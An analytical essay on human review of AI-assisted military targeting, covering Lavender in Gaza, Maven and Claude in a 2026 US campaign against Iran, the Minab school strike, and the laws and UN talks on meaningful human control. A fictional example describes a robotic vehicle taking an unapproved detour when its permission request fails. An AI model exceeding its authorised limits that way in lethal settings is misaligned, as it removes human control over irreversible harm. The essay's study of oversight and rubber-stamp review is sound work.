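On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, seven minutes after takeoff. All 290 people aboard died. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members told the captain it was descending toward them, and one reported a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The display gave the altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising, so an officer had to remember the previous figure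 to tell. Fogarty's findings suggest that several crew members misread the system's output because they expected an attack, whereas *What is Human in Judgment?* describes the crew as rejecting it.

On March 23, 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, received no friend-or-foe signal and fired, killing both airmen. On April 2, false missile tracks led another battery to shoot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel counted about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, software that mistook one in every 1,000 friendly flights for a missile would produce four false alarms for each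 real missile.

Telling crews to trust the machine more might have saved Flight 655 but not the Tornado. A second source of information could have helped in both cases. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, was also watching Flight 655 on radar and had judged it no threat.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender. This Israeli military software scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and added nothing as a human except a "stamp of approval". The officers said reviewers mainly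 checked that the target was a man, because a woman on the list meant the software had made a mistake.

More time would not have improved that check, because a reviewer who only confirms that a target is male will approve the same men in an hour as in 20 seconds. The officers also said that the army had checked several hundred names by hand, found about 90 percent of them correct, and then authorized wide use of the list. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and confirming that targets were male would have removed only the women among them. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 100 analysts 37 ten-hour days.

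The Israeli military told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. That rule could exist even if the officer did ignore it. But the two sides disagree about whether the software proposes people at all. The system's records or a log of the reviews could settle this, but nobody has published either. The Guardian also reported the officers' accounts, but Abraham had shared them with the paper, so its article doesn't independently confirm his. It is unclear how many of the 37,000 got the 20-second check, or how many the army attacked.

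In December 2024, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials described an order issued on October 7, 2023. The order allowed mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. Officers could therefore attack 100 correctly identified fighters and kill as many as 2,000 civilians without breaking the order. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after October 7 but said that its forces had followed the law.

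Commanders also chose the score at which a person counted as a militant. Abraham's sources said that under a broader definition of "militant", the software began to flag police officers and civil defense workers. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people score above 90 and 95 percent of them are fighters, while another 4,000 score between 70 and 90 and 60 percent of them are fighters. Lowering the cutoff from 90 to 70 raises the number of people wrongly marked from 50 to 1,650. A reviewer who caught half the errors would still approve 825 of them. If the officers' accounts are right, the 20 seconds of review probably mattered less than the definition and the cutoff, which the reviewer didn't control.

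### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven had helped match targets with units and generate attack plans in the campaign, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by March 11. It also reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that Israel's military was using Maven. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a House subcommittee, puts the US total at "upwards of 13,000" by mid-May.

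US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Just Security, a law and policy journal, writes that the US "selected" that many. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude, working inside Maven, "suggested" roughly 1,000. Taken literally, the three accounts would mean that people rejected almost none of the software's suggestions, so the outlets are probably using different verbs for the same number.

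Stanley wrote that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and later in the same statement that synchronizing targeting in the region had gone from weeks to hours. These may be different steps, but he didn't define either. The difference matters because a careful review can be done in hours but not in seconds. He gave no error rate or count of rejected targets. He wrote that the question was no longer "whether it works", but didn't mention Minab, the town where a US missile strike had destroyed a school 11 weeks earlier.

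Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN, 2026). CNN's sources said that Claude and other tools flagged potential targets for commanders.

The rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long reviewers had for each target. Planners choose fixed sites well in advance, and people normally review the list again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, former military leaders told Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A cell with 20 people on duty throughout those 48 hours would have 58 minutes of staff time for each of 1,000 targets. Central Command hasn't published how many reviewers it had. According to the officials who have spoken about Minab, the rush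 affected an earlier stage, when analysts were trying to update old records.

### What was at the site in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, the Hindustan Times reports. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A preliminary US inquiry found American forces responsible, according to a New York Times report cited in TRT World's *One of the most devastating military errors*. The satellite images are public, but most of what follows about the military's actions comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

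The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Straight Arrow News, Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* and Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american* describe satellite images that show how the site changed.

| Date | What the images showed, or what someone did |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base form one compound |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
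| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings are visible |
| 2019 | A US analyst records changes at the site in a separate intelligence tool |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people appear to be playing in the schoolyard |
| February 28, 2026 | US missiles hit the school |

Data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labeled the building as part of the military installation, and officers at Central Command reportedly used it to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images, according to a legal analysis in Just Security. Albergotti's sources think the compound was probably on a target list the US had built up over decades. In these accounts, the target came from an old record, and none of them describes Maven or Claude selecting the building.

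Accounts differ on how old the information was. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, the intelligence on many of the opening targets, including this base, was more than ten years old. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old. Both could be right if the label was older than the picture. But a seven-year-old picture would date from about 2019, when the fence and the playground were already there. If reviewers had that picture, its age alone doesn't explain the mistake.

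### Who checked, and what they missed

The analyst's 2019 note stayed in a tool that had no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarizes. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do the work.

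Before the war, analysts rushed to update thousands of records. They started with mobile targets and the sites that most threatened American forces, such as missile launchers, and didn't reach all the fixed ones. This order made sense for protecting troops, and a mobile launcher's location goes out of date faster than a building's. But strikes on buildings are also the easiest to postpone, although waiting might have given people and equipment time to leave the base after the first strikes.

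The targeting system displayed warnings that some records were years old and needed checking, and a senior officer had to approve each such target before it could join the strike list, according to Antena 3's report on CNN's investigation. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Cohen, cites two sources who said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, a person chose to proceed after the software had paused for the kind of human decision that advocates of human control want.

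Less is known about the later checks. Albergotti's sources described what reviewers normally do before a strike but didn't confirm that anyone did it for this target. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but his sources didn't know whether anyone had. The Decoder reports similar doubt about target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which retells a Bloomberg report. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though the command refilled a few posts for the campaign.

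### What part AI played

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, and he argued that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it could have compared the images or searched the internet. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

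Palantir's answer and the officials' complaint could both be correct, because the answer is about what the software did and the complaint is about what its users assumed it would do. Staff who believe that Maven checks for old data will treat a target without an alert as having passed that check, even if Maven never ran it. The West Point experiment didn't test this kind of missed warning.

The two accounts are not fully consistent. CNN's sources described warnings that commanders saw and bypassed, while Bloomberg's described staff relying on Maven to raise problems. The sources may have been describing different people using different programs. It is unclear from any of the accounts whether the warnings in the target-development system also appeared in Maven. That information would help show whether the later reviewers knew the record was old.

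The public evidence therefore indicates that the record was outdated, that a note never reached the target database and, if CNN's sources are right, that commanders set aside warnings. It doesn't support the claim that AI chose the school. It also doesn't show how much the reliance on Maven contributed, because nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether those staff would otherwise have checked the record.

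The Pentagon has been slow to answer such questions. Lawmakers told CNN that the officer leading the inquiry submitted a first version in April. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In early July, the Pentagon still hadn't asked the DIA for its usual detailed review of the strike, and a US official told Cohen that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, while other commanders who could have learned from them were still approving strikes on Iran. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked which procedures let an analyst report a concern about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards.

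### The September hearing

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its co-chairs are James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

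Oliverio reports that witnesses also told the commission that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Two of the witnesses' organizations had already applied similar reasoning to Minab. Amnesty asked investigators to examine how officials gathered the intelligence and chose the target, and whether AI played a role. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, a legal duty that applies whether or not a computer is involved.

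Nobody on the witness list represented the military or a company that sells it software. Matthew Fecteau, an Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, makes the opposing case in *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), writing in a personal capacity. He argues that analysts still verify the intelligence, lawyers review the target and commanders decide, so critics are wrong to picture strikes approved in seconds without meaningful review. He thinks flawed intelligence and the confusion of war were the more likely causes at Minab. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that a human is in the loop, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

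Fecteau is probably right that removing AI would not have saved the school, because a slower staff working from the same database would have found the same label. But much of his evidence for meaningful review is Army doctrine on what staff should do, while the reports on Minab describe warnings set aside and an image check that may never have happened. He also accepts part of the critics' argument, warning that officers may increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

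Neither side has had much information. In a March letter reproduced by Common Dreams, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers were still writing to defense officials about possible AI-assisted errors a week after the hearing.

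### How a careful review can approve the wrong target

An officer can make the same mistake even after spending an hour on a building like the one in Minab, although critics at the hearing focused on speed. This example is hypothetical because Central Command hasn't published what its reviewers saw.

The target record describes a military building. The map shows no protected site there because nobody has added the school to the no-strike list. The damage estimate predicts few civilian deaths because it is based on the purpose listed in the record. A language model summarizes four intelligence reports, all of which describe the base and use a label copied from the record. A lawyer confirms that the law permits an attack on a military building. The officer then opens a satellite image and sees a building at the right coordinates, beside a base. The school in Minab stood inside the same outer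 wall as the Guard base, according to an AP assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so even a recent image could have looked right to someone who expected a base.

The six sources the officer consulted all agree, but five of them rest on one entry typed more than ten years ago, and the officer is interpreting the sixth in light of that entry.

As with the target records at Dynamic Front, extra reviewers help only if one of them has different information. Suppose ten of 1,000 target records are wrong, and a reviewer with a current image and no label would notice nine of the ten.

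| How five reviewers work | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|
| All five read the same record | 10 |
| Four read the record, one examines a current image | 1 |
| Each has a separate, equally good source | Almost none |

A warning that a record is old is separate information, but it's weak when it appears on much of the list. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 records carry the warning, including all ten wrong ones. A commander who overrides every warning will be right 590 times, so each override looks reasonable, but together they lead to ten attacks on the wrong place. If a current image were available for each site and checking it took ten minutes, 20 analysts could check all 600 records in five hours, or 5,000 in less than two days.

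Software could shorten that work. Zee News reported that Palantir added tools to Maven after the strike to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag anything that might disqualify a target, and that these tools have already found some anomalies. They will help most if they search beyond the target database, because an error repeated throughout the database creates no inconsistency. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could catch cases like this one.

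Suppose such a comparison flagged nine of the ten wrong targets and, by mistake, 5 percent of the good ones. Reviewers would have to examine about 59 cases instead of 600, and the team of 20 could finish in half an hour. A warning that is right about one time in seven is also harder to dismiss than one that is right one time in 60. But an officer would still have to be willing to take the target off the list. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders before Minab had that choice and kept the target.

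## The rules on human judgment and what they require of a reviewer

The main legal rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The treaty sets no minimum time for the check.

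### Who has to verify, and how much

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the US, Israel and Iran have not. The Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which applies to every state. The US military's law of war manual also tells commanders to take feasible precautions to verify targets. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, treats the protocol and customary law as the common legal standard behind American, British and NATO policies on military AI.

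Within an army, the duty clearly falls on the officer who approves a strike and on the staff who plan it. Whether it also falls on an analyst who only confirms a label is less clear. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the duty to call off an attack covers only people with the authority and practical ability to do so. The duty would therefore seldom cover a howitzer crew that has a grid reference but no picture of the target.

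Articles 86 and 87 cover some of what Article 57 leaves out. They make commanders responsible for preventing violations by their subordinates if they know about the violations or have information that should have alerted them. If a log shows that a unit approved all 200 of the system's recommendations within a few seconds each, the unit's commander arguably has such information. A commander whose system keeps no log is less likely to be held responsible, so armies have little incentive to keep one.

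Several states, including Britain, define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Those circumstances include how much time there is to check a target. Half a minute of checking may be all that is feasible if a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town, but an hour may be feasible if the same launcher has been sitting in a barn since yesterday.

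### Whether a commander can plead lack of time

No court seems to have ruled on a commander who ran out of time because he had adopted a faster process. The closest guidance comes from a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal. The committee called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". It said a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets, though commanders and aircrews have some discretion over which resources to use. On that reading, the duty begins when the commander designs the process, before anyone looks at a particular target.

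The excuse therefore depends on why time was short. The last column below is an interpretation and not settled law.

| Why the reviewer had little time | Could the commander have arranged more? | Strength of the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy missile was about to land | No | Strong |
| A launcher was about to drive away | Only by risking losing it | Depends on what the launcher would do next |
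| Targets arrived faster than staff could check them | Yes, with more staff or fewer targets | Weak |
| The unit had an hourly quota to meet | Yes, by lowering the quota | Very weak |

If a commander argued that a slow process also leads to deaths, a court would have to weigh that, because military considerations are part of the definition. That argument justifies speed only against targets that are dangerous or likely to move, so it doesn't explain why staff gave a warehouse the same 30 seconds as a launcher.

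Faster software may also make the duty more demanding. If an officer can call up a current satellite image in five seconds, that check is feasible in almost any attack, and skipping it is hard to excuse. An army that has cut hours from the time it takes to process each target can hardly claim that a second look is impractical.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it on January 25, 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

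The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US explained that the word is deliberately flexible, because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. A person might exercise appropriate judgment by examining each target, or by deciding where to switch on a missile-defense system and for how long.

The requirement also concerns how the system is designed. A system with a working "reject" button lets its operator exercise judgment, even if the operator never presses it. The directive requires testing and training as well, but it does not specify how long an officer must look at a target or how many sources to consult.

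An operator's click can affect how the Pentagon classifies a weapon. The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding. A weapon that only attacks targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and generally does not need that approval, unless it also has an autonomous mode. If accepting the software's suggestion counts as selecting a target, a one-second click may keep the weapon out of the category that normally requires senior approval.

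The Cove's article, which discusses events up to April 2026, still cites the 2023 version of the directive. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine that month, but the doctrine is a separate document from the directive. The revision envisions AI initiating actions while people monitor.

### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and Palantir maintains that Maven isn't a weapon. If Palantir is right, an army can buy software that proposes thousands of targets without putting it through the directive's tests for autonomous weapons.

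The UN talks are heading toward a similar gap. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the description as covering systems that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Approving a target, however briefly, is an intervention on any ordinary reading, so software that waits for a person's approval would fall outside the description.

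Sari is more worried that the description covers too much. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" for components, while the final version refers to weapons and components "operating together". In a network, the sensor that finds a target and the program that checks it may change from one attack to the next. An analysis program might therefore be part of an autonomous weapon when its output goes to a launcher that can fire by itself, but only an advisory tool when its output goes to an officer.

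The description also depends on what a system is "capable" of. Taken literally, this would include a weapon that can fire by itself but is currently set to wait for approval. Stuart Russell's complaint about ATLAS was that the Army could easily remove the human step. A literal reading would partly answer him, because the rules would apply before anyone removed that step. But they would not apply to software whose output only goes to a person.

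Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons and of new "means or method of warfare", which could include targeting software. Klaudia Klonowska and Damian Copeland, legal scholars whom The Cove cites, have examined how such reviews should treat AI. The Cove raises the question of whether a state should repeat the review when the underlying model changes. Maven received an update every six days during its use for Ukraine, and repeating a full legal review that often would be impractical. A state could instead test each new version on a fixed set of images and repeat the review only if the recommendations changed substantially.

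Article 57 still applies to the officer who uses the software, however lawyers classify it. An army could therefore give an officer software that nobody has properly tested, and the officer would still have the full duty to verify the targets it suggests.

### What Anthropic refused to allow

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model, which runs inside Maven, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. According to The Cove, a presidential order ended the company's federal contract on February 27. A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, and on April 8 an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic's request for an emergency stay in a related case.

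Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no person involved, though he did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not set limits beyond the law. Both positions are compatible because Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful purpose" would include an autonomous weapon that had passed the senior review.

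Anthropic objected to removing the person, and in Maven a person approves each strike. The dispute had little to do with how carefully that person reviews targets. Even if the company had won everything it asked for, an officer using Claude could still have clicked "accept" on one target after another with little review.

The Cove draws the more practical lesson that an army may lose its AI supplier while still writing its rules. If that happened, its reviewers could no longer use what they had learned about the old model's mistakes.

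### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision on weapons reviews, popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. The group started from two premises. The first was that most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second was that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates that they should, without understanding the situation, isn't really exercising control. This second premise describes the "human rubber stamp" and predates the use of Maven by several years.

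The phrase was popular partly because governments could agree on it while meaning different things. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier reviews by Ekelhof and Eklund to list what most definitions share. Operators need training, clear information and the ability to intervene. They also need enough time to understand what they are seeing, which an officer with 3.6 seconds per target would not have. Developers must have tested the system until it is predictable, and someone must be accountable at every stage from design to retirement.

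The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will in which people control their actions if they would respond to good reasons to act differently. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions.

- *Tracking*: the system's behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
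- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

One way to test for tracking is to change a fact and see whether the outcome changes, such as whether an attack stops when a family parks beside the launcher. Under the theory, either the software or an officer can detect the car. If neither would notice it, the system fails the condition, even though a person approved the strike. Planting errors among the recommendations is a similar test.

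The tracing condition requires one person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for a strike. A commander who fully accepts that responsibility but doesn't know that the model does badly in snow meets only half of the condition. The engineer who knows about the snow may never have thought of himself as responsible for a strike, in which case the two of them together still don't meet it.

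On this account, having a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. People on both sides of the argument about reviewers can therefore use the theory, but it is harder to turn into a rule than "a human must approve every strike".

### What the UN talks produced

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement.

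By 2025, the expert group had replaced "meaningful human control" in its draft with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, applied this standard throughout a weapon's life and included testing, training and measures against bias in data. Reducing bias in data doesn't address automation bias, and may worsen it by making the software more reliable.

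In September 2025, delegates had already argued over what the new phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). At that session, 42 states, not including Australia, signed a statement saying they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The Cove describes the statement as support for meaningful human control, though the draft no longer used that term.

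In a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the original wording on human judgment and control but accepted reordering it to "control and human judgment", because the text made clear that humans would exercise the control. Without that clarification, "human" could be read as applying only to "judgment", and a state might claim that a computer exercised the control.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) assesses the July 2026 draft, which included four specific measures to put human judgment and control into practice. The draft would also prohibit using an autonomous weapon when its effects can't be anticipated and limited, and require tests in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC called the draft a strong enough basis for a treaty, but objected that the group had dropped a rule limiting the targets of autonomous weapons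 to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships.

That rule would matter because some civilian objects are lawful targets only while soldiers are using them. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then returns to normal service before the weapon strikes. Under the dropped rule, an autonomous weapon could attack a rocket launcher standing in a field, but not a barn with a launcher inside.

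Campaigners wanted the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to order one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). When the conference ended early on November 21, governments had agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and "develop" replaced it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

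Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report. The experts will recommend whether the result should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained to the Los Angeles Times that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue" for a 14th year.

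Either way, little would change for officers who approve targets in exercises like Scarlet Dragon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but that no protocol yet sets specific bans and limits. A protocol based on the September description would not cover systems that wait for a person's approval, so it would not require anyone to approve carefully.

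### Judging each target or setting limits in advance

People who support human control disagree about when it should happen. Some want a person to deliberate on each target. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful control over it. The International Committee of the Red Cross was still using the phrase during the review conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

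The best argument for this view is that the facts that make an attack lawful can change in minutes. An earlier test can show that a model recognizes launchers, but not whether a family is sheltering beside a particular launcher. A person or a system therefore has to check shortly before the attack. The rule against excessive harm also requires weighing the military gain from that particular attack against the particular lives it would put at risk.

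The other side holds that the most influential decisions come before the final review, when officers write the rules of engagement, test the software and limit where and when it may be used. A cutoff score or a limit on civilian deaths affects every target on a list, and staff can think about it for weeks. The last reviewer often has only a few seconds and sees the same data as the software, so requiring that person's approval may mostly provide someone to blame.

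Each side has a good reply to the other. Those who want deliberation can say that limits go out of date. A rule that allows attacks only on military buildings does not protect a school that the record still lists as part of a base. Those who prefer earlier control can reply that a reviewer who reads the same record will make the same mistake, so a fresh picture matters more than who or what looks at it.

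Limits on area and target type, combined with a human reviewer, can catch more wrong targets than either does alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Limits that exclude 80 percent of the wrong ones leave ten, and a reviewer who catches 70 percent leaves 15. Using both leaves three, as long as their errors are unrelated. If the limits and the reviewer both depend on the same old map, as many as ten could remain.

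Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", which they credit to an earlier paper by Devitt. They base it on mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets limits and leaves subordinates to work out the details. They argue that supervising a machine step by step gives up the speed that makes it useful, and becomes impossible when an enemy jams the radio link.

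In one fictional example, a robotic vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to ask before taking any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle's request for permission doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through.

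That was probably the right choice for the wounded soldier. But the example is a poor model for attacks, because a commander can approve a detour halfway through but can't call back a shell. The example involves no weapon, and a commander could give a weapon the opposite instruction, to hold fire whenever the link fails. But then a human would have to approve every shot, which "command" was supposed to make less necessary. "Command" fits best where mistakes are reversible or where the commander can set limits that hold reliably without supervision, such as a patch of open sea with no civilian ships.

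### Both views applied to one fire mission

The table compares the Ivy Sting 2 fire mission at Fort Carson, which began when software labeled a wreck as a tank, with the same process used on a busy road in a war.

| Question | At Fort Carson | On a road in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone identify the tank without relying on the label? | Yes, from the drone video or the hill | Perhaps from the video, if there is time |
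| Had developers tested the model on similar scenes? | They had trained it on the range's own wrecks | Probably not |
| Did limits on the area keep civilians out? | Yes, staff had cleared the range | No |
| Did limits on target type settle whether the tank was hostile? | Yes, only practice targets were there | No, both armies might use that tank |

Supporters of earlier control can fairly count the Fort Carson mission as a success for their view, because the cleared range kept civilians safe whether or not the soldiers looked closely at the tank. Someone who wants deliberation on every target would still ask what the soldiers examined and for how long, though the answer could hardly have changed the result.

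On the road, the process fails by both standards because it would lack the earlier controls, which were the range boundary, the known target and a model trained on the range's terrain. The officer would have to make up for their absence while reviewing a finished fire mission with a crew waiting. An army that wants to rely on earlier controls in combat must set new limits for each place it fights. If it can't, it needs to give the reviewer more time than the officer had in the exercise.

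### Ninety seconds in Australia

The Cove's article describes an Australian commander who must make such a decision with no standard to follow. At 2:47 a.m., an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff have spent 16 hours studying daily life around it. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer's advice. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, checks one point with the ally by radio, and approves. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

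The score of 0.94 is less reassuring than it looks, because the target is one of seven on that night's list. If all seven had the same score, and the scores were accurate and the errors independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 35 percent. The score may also refer only to what the object is, not to who is near it or whether attacking it is lawful.

Australia's military AI policy of March 2026 requires uses of AI to be lawful, to follow the department's values and to have controls in proportion to the risk. The article objects that these requirements don't specify what a commander should do before approving a recommendation from software that the commander didn't build and can't fully inspect. According to the article, no ally has settled this either. The US refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to "appropriate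 levels of judgment and care". An officer could meet all three standards and still not know whether, for example, to check a second video feed before approving a target.

The article proposes that the Australian military publish a table setting a standard for each combination of targeting phase, speed and role of the AI, rather than adopt "meaningful human control" as its doctrine. With five phases, three speeds and three roles, the table would have 45 entries, and the article leaves all of them for the military to fill in.

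In the meantime, the author offers five draft procedures for units to try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and where the data came from, and the commander acknowledges each. In another, riskier strikes need a second person's approval. A third would flag recommendations based on doubtful data, but the flag "does not stop the strike" and only changes the paperwork and the later review. In a fourth, the legal officer asks the commander five questions, and a fifth requires a record for review after each strike.

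The legal officer's first question, whether the target is lawful on the evidence "we hold, independent of the AI", is the most useful because a "no" gives the commander a clear reason to refuse. Five questions in 30 seconds allows only six seconds for each question and its answer. If the opening call takes 15 seconds and a second approver takes 30, the commander has 15 left to look at anything. Staff could answer most of the questions in advance, because the model's name, the source of the data and the applicable rules of engagement don't change in the last 90 seconds.

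The article also treats the 90-second limit as unavoidable, although the ally had been working on the target for 16 hours. The limit was unavoidable if the target was about to drive away, but if the software only notified the commander at the end of the process, someone could have asked for an Australian check hours earlier. Article 57 gives a good reason to do so.

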